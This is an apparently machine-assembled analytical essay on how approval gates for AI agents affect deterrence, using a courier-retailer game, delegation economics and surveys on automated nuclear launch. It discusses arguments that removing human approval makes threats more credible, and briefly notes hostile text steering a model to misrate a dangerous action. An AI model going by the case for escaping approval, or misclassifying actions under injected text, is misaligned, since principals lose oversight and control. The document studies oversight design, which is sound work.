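# How Approval Requirements for AI Agents Affect Deterrence, Credibility and Exploitation by Opponents

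## What an authorization gate is, and the deterrence problem it enters

An authorization gate is a rule that an AI agent must obtain approval before it takes actions of a stated kind or severity. An AI agent here is a program built around a large language model that plans a step, carries it out with its tools, observes the result and repeats. Organisations mostly put gates on agents to catch errors, such as a payment to the wrong account or the deletion of a live database. But some agents also deal with adversaries, and an adversary who knows that an agent needs approval to retaliate may expect less retaliation and act on that expectation. The gate may also spare an opponent who did nothing wrong, because somebody checks before the agent strikes.

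Suppose a retailer pays to use a courier company's order-tracking service. An agent manages each firm's side, and the contract limits the retailer to a fixed number of queries an hour. In the week before a holiday, the retailer's agent starts sending three times that number, which slows the service for everyone else. The courier's agent can file a complaint or throttle (slow down) the retailer's traffic without asking anyone, but it needs approval from the courier's operations manager to cut the retailer off.

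The courier is the *principal*, the person, firm or state on whose behalf the agent acts. The operations manager is the *approver*, whoever can grant or refuse a request at the gate; a committee, an official, the principal or another computer system could also fill this role. The *threshold* is the severity above which the agent's own action needs approval. Disconnection lies above it and throttling lies below. Because the threshold depends on the severity of the agent's action, not the retailer's, even a grave provocation does not by itself remove the need for approval. The *waiting time* runs from the agent's request to the approver's answer, and might be ten minutes on a Tuesday afternoon but fourteen hours on a Saturday night. Disconnection is an *escalatory action*, one that raises the cost or intensity of a conflict. The retailer is the *challenger*, the party that may provoke, and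 the courier is the *defender*, the party whose agent may respond.

The case is invented but close to practice. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe agents that already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart within set limits. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, but Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension. They also point out that a firm cannot reverse on its own a commitment its agent has made to another firm, which makes approval attractive once agents deal with other companies. The firm has to rely on goodwill, the contract's dispute process or the courts, all of which are far slower than the agents.

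### How organisations specify gates

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had removed another customer from a gym's waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded by urging people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where outside services or other users may be involved.

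Most current guidance sorts actions into tiers by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of Amazon's design guidance for its cloud customers, has three tiers called autonomous, notify and approve. An autonomous action simply goes ahead. A notify action also goes ahead, but the system tells an operator about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a short window to this tier, thirty seconds in its example, in which the user can cancel. An approve action waits until a person agrees to it.

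The documents differ somewhat on what belongs in the top tier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists messages to outsiders, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also calls for a checkpoint for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median, and lets users set their own limits, for example on purchase size. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies abroad, also varies the approver according to the stakes. Several agents must agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action needs both their agreement and a human's approval. Disconnecting the retailer would almost certainly need approval under any of these schemes. The courier could restore the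 connection in seconds, but the retailer would not get back the orders it lost in the meantime.

The approver does not have to be human. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user can choose whether the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave its sandbox (the confined area in which it works), or never asks. Requests go to the user by default, but under the option described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, eligible requests go to a second agent, which presumably answers much faster than a person would.

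An opponent may also try to influence which tier an action is assigned to. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against leaving that decision to a language model that reads the untrusted material accompanying the request, since hostile text could cause the model to rate a dangerous action as harmless. It recommends giving fixed rules the final authority. The warning is quite relevant to disputes between firms, because the other side writes much of what the agent reads.

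An approver may also fail to reply. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the agent continues after approval, terminates after rejection, and either terminates or holds after a timeout, depending on how the organisation has configured it. AWS advises passing the request to a second reviewer or to management, or else falling back on a safe default, "typically blocking the operation". IMDA recommends denial by default when supervisors are unreachable, and ASD wants agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers. Under all of these rules, an unanswered request is refused or at least delayed. That is sensible for a payment, which can usually go out the next day. In the dispute over the tracking service, it favours the retailer, who benefits as much when the operations manager doesn't pick up the phone as when the manager refuses.

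In the "notify" tier, by contrast, the action goes through unless somebody cancels it, so an absent supervisor does not protect the opponent. Both arrangements put a human "in the loop", but they are very different for an opponent deciding whether to provoke.

A principal can also give *pre-authorization*, which is approval in advance for a defined response to a defined event. The nearest equivalent in current practice is what AWS calls a persistent trust grant. A reviewer approves a pattern of operation once, and later operations that match it proceed without a new request. AWS recommends that each grant be revocable and limited to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. It also recommends either excluding higher-risk operations or having reviewers reconfirm them at intervals. A courier that followed this advice might pre-authorize throttling but probably not disconnection, at least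 not indefinitely.

These sources are recommendations and product documentation. They show how builders can set gates and how agencies would like them to, but not how many firms do. Most of their examples are routine administrative tasks. The closest to retaliation is permanently blocking a bank account, which *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists among the actions suited to human approval.

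### Deterrence and the challenge-and-answer game

*Deterrence* means preventing an action by making the other side expect that it will not be worthwhile. A defender can do this by *denial*, with responses that stop the challenger from gaining, or by *punishment*, with responses that harm the challenger after it has gained. Throttling is mostly denial, since it stops the retailer's extra queries from getting through. Disconnection on the day after the rush is punishment, because the retailer has already benefited and the courier can only make it regret that.

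Threatened punishment deters a challenger only if the challenger believes, before acting, that the defender will carry it out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about advanced AI, defines a credible commitment as "one that adversaries believe will be upheld". *Credibility* can therefore be expressed as the probability that the challenger assigns to the defender carrying out a threat. The defender's private resolve affects deterrence only to the extent that it changes that probability.

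A small game models the problem precisely. The challenger moves first and either provokes or holds back. If it provokes, the defender either answers or does nothing. The challenger gains G = 4 if the provocation goes unanswered and loses L = 6 if the defender answers. The provocation harms the defender by H in either case. Answering lowers the defender's payoff by a further 2 and undoes none of the harm.

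| Course of events | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No provocation | 0 | 0 |
| Provocation, no answer | +4 | −H |
| Provocation, answer | −6 | −H − 2 |

In the courier's case, G is the value to the retailer of getting its holiday orders through on capacity it had not paid for, and L is the retailer's net loss if it is disconnected. The 2 is the fees and goodwill the courier gives up by losing a customer, and H is the slow service its other customers have already suffered.

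Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. After a provocation, the defender gets −H by not responding and −H − 2 by responding, so it prefers not to respond, however large H is. A challenger who foresees this will provoke and get a payoff of 4. Threatening to respond beforehand makes no difference, because carrying out the threat is never in the defender's interest once the provocation has happened.

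Now suppose the challenger is unsure and puts the probability of an answer at p. Provoking then has the expected payoff

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Holding back pays 0. The challenger is deterred when provoking pays no more than that, that is, when (1 − p)G ≤ pL. Collecting the terms in p gives G ≤ p(G + L), and so

p ≥ G / (G + L) = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4.

At p = 0.3, a provocation is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 to the challenger, who goes ahead. At p = 0.5 it is worth −1, so the challenger holds back. At p = 0.4 it is worth 0, and the usual convention is to assume that the challenger does not provoke.

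A threat can deter even if the challenger thinks an answer is less likely than not. The probability required depends on the stakes. With a loss of 12 instead of 6, a probability of 0.25 would be enough, while a prize of 9 with the original loss would raise the requirement to 0.6. Denial also lowers the requirement. If throttling alone cut the retailer's gain to 2 and left everything else unchanged, the threat of disconnection would need a credibility of only 0.25.

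For simplicity, the game assumes that the parties meet only once, so the defender has no reputation to protect, and that both know what is at stake. It also assumes that every provocation is real and recognisable, which will matter a great deal for gates.

### Three claims about what a gate does

The defender in this game would rather not answer, so any p above zero must have a source other than the defender's preference. One source is a *commitment*, an arrangement that makes a party do later what it would then prefer not to do. A machine that answers automatically could serve as one, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports experiments in which delegation to autonomous agents seems to work as a commitment. A gate on the machine returns the decision to a person at the moment when the defender would prefer not to answer.

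The claim that gates weaken threats rests on the possibility of human intervention. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that commitments "may only be credible to the extent that a human cannot intervene". They add that this increases the incentive to delegate to AI agents. A firm or state that wants opponents to believe its threats therefore has a reason to take people out of the decision, even if it considers this unsafe.

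Hammond and colleagues argue this but do not test it, and one of their own examples complicates the argument. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted it and did not intervene. An enemy who had counted on them to intervene would have been wrong. However, that system fired unless somebody stopped it, whereas most gates on AI agents hold the action until somebody approves it. The challenger therefore has to estimate how often the approver will allow a response, and in the game above deterrence holds if that estimate is at least 0.4.

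A gate might also invite exploitation by an opponent who studies the rule and plans around it. The retailer could keep its overuse just small enough that no operations manager would disconnect a paying customer over it. Or it could send its excess queries on Saturday night and finish before anyone at the courier reads the approval request. Either plan could work even if the approver isn't timid, as long as the retailer has a fair idea of where the threshold lies or how long approval takes. The claim that gates invite exploitation therefore depends heavily on what opponents can find out.

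The case for gates is that they slow escalation. The game assumes that provocations are deliberate, but the surge in queries could come from a software fault or from a third party using the retailer's credentials. If the courier's agent retaliates automatically, the courier loses 2 and the retailer loses 6 over nothing, and the retailer's agent may well hit back. Hammond and colleagues warn of this danger in the same passage where they link credibility to the absence of human intervention. Their example is a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system, and they recommend that in high-stakes settings nobody should be able to remove humans from the loop entirely. They also suggest research into agents that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change, which would make mistakes easier to correct but, by their own account of credibility, might make threats easier to doubt.

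These claims can all be true, although people who defend one often write as if it excluded the others. The same gate on the courier's agent could embolden a retailer that knows the operations manager is away for the weekend, and on Monday stop the courier from wrongly disconnecting a customer over a software fault.

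## How handing a threat to a machine makes it more believable

Disconnecting the retailer leaves the courier 2 worse off and repairs nothing, so the retailer in the game expects no response. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much of the early work on deterrence, described a way to make such threats believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The courier can hand the decision to somebody who will not make the same calculation. According to *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, the economic literature that treats a delegate's contract as a commitment towards a third party goes back to Schelling.

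Schelling argued that a delegate with different incentives, or with instructions it cannot change, can carry out a threat its principal would abandon. A debt collector who keeps a third of what he recovers will sue over a bill that a shop would have written off to keep a customer. A parking attendant with no power to cancel fines will issue one however good the driver's excuse. The shop and the council might well relent if asked in time, so much of the threat's force comes from the debtor and the driver being unable to reach them.

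These incentives can be small. Suppose the courier lets a contracts officer decide alone on disconnections and cuts her pay by a tenth of whatever the company loses. Disconnecting the retailer then costs her 0.2. If the courier also pays her 0.3 for each serious breach she punishes, she gains 0.1 by disconnecting, and a retailer that has read her contract should expect her to do it. The retailer's payoff from provoking is now −6 instead of 4, so it stays within its limit. The courier avoids the harm H and never has to pay the bonus.

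An AI agent doesn't need a bonus. The courier can instruct it to disconnect any customer that sends three times its permitted queries, and can prevent anyone from changing the instruction during a dispute. If the retailer knows this and trusts the agent to follow its instructions, p = 1. Language models sometimes fail to follow instructions, but in this game deterrence holds as long as the retailer thinks the agent will comply at least 40% of the time.

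Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved a much more general result for games in which players can hire agents to play for them and everybody knows the agents' contracts. With suitable contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can be made better off without making another worse off. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player relies on a threat they would rather drop when the time came. This means that visible, binding contracts can turn an empty threat into one that the agent will want to carry out.

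This helps the courier, but it could help the retailer just as much. Two of the running game's three outcomes are Pareto optimal, the one in which the retailer behaves and the one in which it overuses the service without being disconnected. Suppose the retailer moves first and gives its own agent an unchangeable instruction to send the extra queries whatever the courier does. Once the courier knows this, its threat to disconnect can no longer change the retailer's behaviour, and carrying it out would still lower its own payoff by 2, so it does better to put up with the overuse. If both firms bind their agents without knowing that the other has done so, the retailer ends up with −6 and the courier with −H − 2, the worst result for each. Schelling later compared commitments to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve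 loses. Throwing away the wheel helps a driver only if the other driver sees it and can still steer.

### Experiments with human delegates

Economists have tested parts of this argument in the laboratory, mostly with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The responder is in much the same position as the courier. If she is offered 2 out of 10, she can punish the proposer only by giving up the 2, so a proposer who thinks she cares only about money will expect her to accept.

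Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, let the players use delegates in this game. Proposers who used one got a larger share, whether delegation was required or optional. Fershtman and Gneezy point out that commitment can't explain this, because the proposer was not using the delegate to commit to anything. Responders do depend on a threat, but their share fell when they used a delegate and the proposer could not observe the delegation, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer.

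So handing over a threat strengthens it only if the opponent believes that the delegate is tougher than the principal. AI agents may have trouble meeting this condition. A retailer whose staff have spent years talking obliging customer-service bots into refunds might expect the courier's agent to give in easily too, unless the retailer knows about the fixed instruction.

Delegates can also make agreement harder to reach. Face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory, yet bargaining often seems to break down outside it. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, suspected that this is because real negotiators usually represent somebody else. In their experiment, bargaining through agents was substantially less efficient than bargaining face to face, so the parties left more of the possible gains unclaimed. In the simplest theory of commitment, as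 Chlass and Miettinen note in introducing an experiment on irrevocable commitments, commitment should typically change only how the gains are divided if both sides know exactly what each would lose by backing down. The inefficiency that Schotter and colleagues found departs from this prediction, which suggests that real bargainers misjudge each other's commitments, or at least that their delegates too often refuse to concede.

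*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) raises a different doubt. In its experiment, the owners of two rival firms chose whether to pay the managers who set output for profit alone or to add a bonus for sales, which gives a manager a reason to produce aggressively. In theory, owners should choose the bonus, for the same reason that the courier would reward its contracts officer for punishing breaches. The owners in the experiment rarely did, and they were right not to, because managers whose contracts differed from their rivals' did not behave as the theory predicts. A commitment benefits the side that makes it only if the opponent responds as predicted, and people often respond differently.

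The delegates in these experiments were people, who had their own ideas about fairness and could misread a contract. A program with a fixed rule is closer to the kind of delegate that Schelling and Fershtman, Judd and Kalai had in mind.

### Nuclear threats under human and automated control

The most direct evidence on whether machines make threats more believable comes from nuclear strategy. The nearest historical case is Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once switched on, it monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a protected bunker. Dead Hand therefore still required human approval, but from someone who would probably survive an American first strike that might have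 killed the leaders.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, examined what would happen if a computer made the launch decision itself. Their reasoning follows Schelling's. A leader who threatens a country that can strike back has overwhelming reasons not to carry out the threat. A computer launches when its programmed conditions are met, regardless of the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to weigh them.

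In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In the running game, NATO is the challenger and Russia the defender, even though Russia started the war. An aggressor can use a credible threat to protect what it has taken, like the retailer with the bound agent.

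One group in the first study read that Putin would make the final decision on a launch. A second group read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the NATO action, and that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The second group also read that the system was on.

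Schwartz and Horowitz then asked respondents to estimate the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and how strongly they would support the UK crossing it. They also asked how likely Russia was to launch by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment three times. The exact percentages for Members of Parliament (MPs) in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025).

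| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Versions of the threat compared | Between two groups | Between two groups | By the same MPs, in random order |
| Text states who makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 38.5% under human control, 39.1% with automation (no significant difference) |
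| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 26.3% under human control, 28.2% with automation (no significant difference) |

MPs put the chance of nuclear use at nearly 40% when the threat depended on Putin's own decision, and automating the threat barely changed their estimate. Simple theory predicts a far larger gap, with a probability of 0 for the human's threat and 1 for the machine's. Whether Putin made an explicit threat at all mattered more to MPs. In the earlier version of the paper, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after a vague public warning, about four points below their estimate for an explicit threat under human control.

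Automation had a clearer effect on the public in Study 1. The share who "strongly opposed" crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%, though between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported crossing it despite the threat. The game suggests that a 12-point rise in credibility doesn't change more minds partly because it changes the decision only for people who were already fairly close to their own threshold. With the payoffs used earlier, a challenger whose p rises from 0.3 to 0.42 crosses the threshold of 0.4 and holds back. One who moves from 0.1 to 0.22 still provokes, and one who moves from 0.5 to 0.62 was already holding back.

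The MPs' answers are harder to explain, since they became less willing to cross the line without finding the threat any more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible reasons. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of the computer's credibility, and so preferred to avoid the worst case because nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

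Another possibility is that MPs expected a worse outcome from an automated launch, perhaps because they doubted that anyone could stop the system after the first missile. In the game, this would increase L and leave p unchanged. A challenger facing p = 0.39 and L = 6 provokes, because the required probability is 0.4. If L rises to 7, the required probability falls to 4/11, or about 0.36, and the same challenger holds back. The survey included no question about how much damage MPs expected, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

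The findings on accidents complicate the case for automation, even for someone who cares only about deterrence. A threat works by making provocation more dangerous than restraint. If the machine might strike anyway, restraint is less attractive. Let a be the probability that the challenger suffers an answer despite holding back, and assume for simplicity that it would lose the same L. Holding back then pays −aL instead of 0, and deterrence requires

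p ≥ (G + aL) / (G + L).

With G = 4, L = 6 and a = 0.1, the required credibility rises from 0.4 to 0.46. An increase of 13 points in a, as in Study 1, would raise the requirement by about 8 points and offset roughly two-thirds of the 12.3 points that automation added to p. In a nuclear crisis, L is far larger than G, so the requirement would rise by almost the full 13 points and the advantage from automation would disappear.

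Yet respondents in Study 1 did become more opposed to crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may encourage the target to back down. That makes sense if people think backing down would end the danger, for instance because Russia would then switch the system off. The MPs saw no significant difference in accident risk. Schwartz and Horowitz think they may have had more faith than the public in the testing a government would do first.

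The surveys also gave automation an advantage it would rarely have in practice, because respondents learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the threat was real. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article about the study, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a government would struggle to prove it had automated its launch decisions. Leaders dislike giving up control, and no state would publish the source code for an enemy to study. If automation strengthens threats, a state also has a reason to claim that it has automated when it has not. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) found similar false claims in a variant of the ultimatum game, where the proposer could let a third person decide on the offer and the responder could not check who had decided. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it.

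An opponent does not have to be certain, however. Suppose the retailer believes with probability q that the courier's agent really will disconnect it automatically, and otherwise expects a human to do so with probability h. The credibility of the threat is then

p = q + (1 − q)h.

If h = 0.2, the threat reaches the required 0.4 when q is only 0.25. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that a reasonable suspicion that the system is on may be enough to make the other side consider backing down. They describe the changes they found, of 9 to 13 percentage points, as "meaningful but modest".

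### What the surveys suggest about human control

Of the two versions of the threat, the one in which Putin decides is closer to an agent with an authorization gate, since a person has to choose to act after the provocation. On that reading, adding a gate to a fully automated threat would have lowered its credibility by about 12 points with the public in Study 1 and by about half a point with MPs. These numbers may be a poor guide to the courier's problem. An operations manager who disconnects a customer risks some revenue and an unpleasant phone call, whereas a leader who launches a nuclear weapon risks the destruction of his country. The manager may therefore be less reluctant to carry out the threat, in which case automating it would add less credibility and a gate would remove less. On the other hand, the retailer may deal with the courier every day and learn from experience whether the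 courier's manager gives in.

Schwartz and Horowitz realised that an automated launch system might have an override, so for Study 2 they removed the sentence in Study 1 stating that a computer would make the final decision, along with the matching sentence about Putin in the other version. With the new wording, automation no longer produced a statistically significant fall in support for crossing the line. Perhaps some respondents imagined that somebody in Moscow could still stop the launch, and found the threat less frightening.

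But the comparison doesn't test that explanation. Study 2 didn't mention an override and still told respondents that the response would be automated, so we can't tell how many of them thought of an override. The wording changed in both versions, so the gap could have narrowed because the automated threat seemed more controllable or because Putin's personal role seemed less clear. The two studies also used different samples five months apart and did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. A significant result in one study and an insignificant result in the next don't establish that the effects differ, particularly since Schwartz and Horowitz report that the estimate in Study 2 was less precise and in the same direction.

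The credibility results also fit the explanation rather badly, because automation still significantly increased the perceived chance of nuclear use in Study 2. If respondents had pictured a human stopping the launch, they should have thought a launch less likely, and the advantage of automation should have weakened on that measure first. A proper test would randomly assign people to read about a computer that launches on its own, one that launches unless an official stops it, or one that cannot launch until an official approves.

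## The approver's veto: how a gate weakens a commitment

The courier's contracts officer gains 0.1 by disconnecting a retailer that breaks its limit, so her threat to disconnect is believable as long as her contract stays the same. Once the retailer has sent its excess queries, though, disconnecting it would cost the courier 2 in lost business and 0.1 in extra pay for the officer, which gives the courier a good reason to change her contract. If the courier offers her 0.2 to leave the retailer connected, she earns more than she would by disconnecting it, and the courier saves 1.9. A retailer that expects this offer has little reason to fear disconnection.

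Economists use the word *renegotiation* for changing a delegate's instructions after the other side has moved. An authorization gate makes renegotiation routine, because the agent must stop after the provocation and ask whether its principal still wants to carry out the threat. Renegotiating with an AI agent is also cheaper than with a person, because the contracts officer can hold out for her 0.2, while an AI agent has no bonus to protect and the operations manager can refuse its request.

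*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts with capital investment, which is harder to undo. A firm that builds an oversized factory to deter rivals can't get its money back if a rival enters the market anyway, whereas a firm and its manager can cancel a contract as soon as both want to. An agent that nobody can override resembles the factory, and an approval gate makes it more like the contract.

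### What renegotiation does to a threat

Renegotiation matters because a pair of plans can be a Nash equilibrium without being subgame perfect. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own plan. In the running game, "the retailer behaves, and the courier would disconnect it otherwise" is a Nash equilibrium because the courier never has to carry out its threat. Subgame perfection is stricter, and the same plans fail it because the courier would rather drop the threat if the retailer misbehaved. A binding contract is useful because it lets a player keep a plan that holds up in a Nash equilibrium but not in a subgame perfect one.

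Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, asked how much of this advantage remains when the parties can rewrite the contract. One of their examples is a small ultimatum game. The proposer makes either a low offer, worth 1 to the responder, or a high offer, worth 3, and the responder gets 0 if she rejects it. She would accept either offer, so the proposer makes the low one. She would do better if she could commit to rejecting low offers.

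She therefore signs a contract with a neutral third party, who charges a fee of, say, 0.5. She will pay him 0.5 if she rejects a low offer or accepts a high one, and 2 if she does anything else. Accepting a low offer would now leave her with 1 − 2 = −1, and rejecting it would leave her with −0.5, so she would reject it. A proposer who knows about the contract makes the high offer, and she ends up with 2.5 instead of 1.

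Suppose the two of them can change the contract after seeing the offer, and the offer is low. Under the original terms, she loses 0.5 and he gains 0.5, for a total of zero. If she accepts the offer instead, they have 1 to share. She can give him 0.9 to release her and keep 0.1, which both prefer to the original terms. The proposer foresees this and makes the low offer. If nothing prevents renegotiation, the commitment disappears completely, whether or not the proposer could see the contract.

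The result changes if the third party can see whether she accepted but never learns what the proposer offered. Their contract can then depend only on her own action. She pays him 0.5 if she accepts, and he pays her 0.5 if she rejects. With a high offer, she accepts and keeps 2.5. With a low offer she gets 0.5 either way, and in the equilibrium that Gerratana and Koçkesen construct she rejects it. (A slightly larger payment for rejecting would break the tie.)

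If she receives a low offer, she gains by accepting it only if he lowers his fee below 0.5. But when she asks him to, he assumes that she has a high offer, which she would accept even if she owed him the full 0.5, so he refuses. Her threat remains credible because she can't prove to him that the offer is low.

An uninformed third party doesn't always make a commitment credible. Gerratana and Koçkesen also consider a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The first player chooses an event, and the second would like to commit to attending her own favourite whatever he chooses. Because she would attend the same event either way, the third party expects the same fee whichever event the first player chose. If she offers the third party an extra 0.5 to release her, he gains regardless of the first player's choice, so he doesn't need to know it.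 She gains too, because joining the first player is worth 1 to her. Her threat is therefore not credible, even though the third party knows no more than in the ultimatum example.

### Delay, private information and the default

Delay can also protect a commitment. Bester and Sákovics (2000), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, studied a seller who can bargain with a buyer directly or send an intermediary. The intermediary can break off talks to renegotiate his own contract with the seller, but this takes time. They show that the loss from this delay preserves part of the commitment, and that the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough. The gains are smaller in markets where traders can easily find another partner.

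*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) examines a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract commits the firm to producing so much if the competitor enters that entry would not be worthwhile. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers would both rather produce less. If they have the same information, they will rewrite the contract, so it does not deter entry.

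But if one side knows something the other doesn't, they may fail to agree on a reduction. Suppose only the firm knows how strong demand is. When it asks the workers to accept reduced output because demand is weak, they may suspect a ploy to cut their pay, and so hold the firm to the original terms. Dewatripont points out that unequal information, which usually harms the parties to a contract when they want to share risks, can help them commit themselves against an outsider.

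All three obstacles have rough counterparts at a gate. An operations manager who cannot read the traffic logs is like the third party who never sees the offer. The waiting time resembles the intermediary's delay. And the courier's account manager may know much better than the operations manager how valuable the retailer's business is, just as the firm in the last example knows more about demand than its workers do.

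The comparison fails when nobody reaches a decision. In these models, the original contract then stays in force and the threat goes ahead, whereas at most gates the action waits. A manager who can't tell whether the surge in queries is real will probably refuse to disconnect the retailer, and a slow answer delays the disconnection. The obstacles that preserve a threat in the models therefore protect the retailer at an ordinary gate.

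The models' predictions would hold better if the agent disconnected the retailer unless somebody cancelled within, say, ten minutes. A busy manager would often let the disconnection go ahead. If the account manager rang to ask for leniency, the operations manager might suspect him of protecting his commission and refuse to intervene. But a manager who knew very little might cancel to be safe.

The models also assume that the person who must consent to a change has interests of his own. The third party wants his fee and the workers want their wages. But the courier's manager and its AI agent both work for the courier, so neither has a reason to insist on the original threat.

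### How often the approver says yes

Real approvers don't refuse every request. Let *a* now be the challenger's estimate of the probability that the approver says yes. (In the discussion of nuclear threats, it stood for the risk of an accidental answer.) If the agent always asks after a provocation and always carries out what the approver allows, the credibility of the threat is *a*, and the gated threat deters the retailer as long as *a* is at least 0.4. At *a* = 0.3, a challenge earns 1.0 on average, and at *a* = 0.6 it loses 2.0. Only the approver's willingness differs between the two cases.

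In the original game, the approver would always refuse, because disconnection costs 2 and brings no benefit. Suppose it also brings a benefit b, perhaps because it warns other customers to keep to their limits. The manager then approves whenever b is greater than 2. If the retailer thinks b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5, it puts the chance of approval at (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6 and behaves. A larger retailer, whose departure would cost the courier 3.5, puts the chance at (5 − 3.5) / 5 = 0.3 and provokes. The gate therefore leaves the courier most exposed to the customers whose departure would cost it most.

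At the other extreme, the principal would carry out the threat willingly. If a stranger's program is guessing passwords on the tracking service, blocking it has no downside for the courier, and the manager will approve every time. Here *a* is close to 1, and the need for approval barely weakens the threat, at least if the manager answers promptly.

A gate can also reduce credibility without changing what a particular challenger does. Suppose the retailer expects an agent without a gate to follow its instruction to disconnect 95% of the time. With a gate and an approver who agrees 60% of the time, credibility falls to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. This is still above the required 0.4, so the retailer is deterred in either case. But if the retailer stood to gain 12 instead of 4, deterring it would require a credibility of 12 / 18, or about 0.67, and it would exploit only the agent with the gate. A gate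 therefore weakens deterrence only when the approver would refuse often enough to tempt a challenger, which is most likely with threats the principal would hate to carry out.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Some threats are so harmful to carry out that no approver would agree to them. Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to one way of making them useful, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes his example of two climbers arguing furiously while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because the rope would pull both in, but one can move closer to the edge. He only has to convince the other that he will accept a higher risk of falling, as another History News Network article explains about a similar puzzle.

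The courier could do something similar. Suppose that ending the relationship for good would cost each firm 40. No manager would order that over one busy weekend, but the courier could instruct its agent to draw a random number every hour while the overuse continues, with a one-in-twenty chance that the draw ends the relationship. Each draw costs each firm 2 on average, which the courier might accept if it expects the retailer to stop quickly. Over ten hours, the chance of a break reaches 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the retailer's expected loss is about 16, four times what it gains from the extra queries.

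A gate requires the agent to get approval before it ends the relationship. When the unlucky number comes up, the manager faces a certain loss of 40 instead of a one-in-twenty risk of it, so she refuses. The retailer knows she will, so it can ignore the draws. The threat was believable without the gate because nobody had to choose to end the relationship after the number was drawn.

The gate's effect depends on where it is placed. If the manager has to approve the start of the hourly draws but can't intervene afterwards, she is deciding whether to accept an average loss of 2 an hour, and she might well agree. Most firms would understandably be horrified by either version, since the surge could be a software fault. A gate on the final step removes both the threat and the risk of an accident.

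### Choosing an approver with more reason to approve

A principal with a reluctant approver could pick a different one. The operations manager may have a sales target that is harder to meet when a customer leaves. The head of the network, who hears from every other customer when the service slows down, would probably be more willing to disconnect the offender. Suppose she counts only half of the lost revenue, so her cost of disconnecting the large retailer is 1.75 instead of 3.5. If the benefits are as before, the chance of approval rises from 0.3 to (5 − 1.75) / 5 = 0.65, which is enough to deter.

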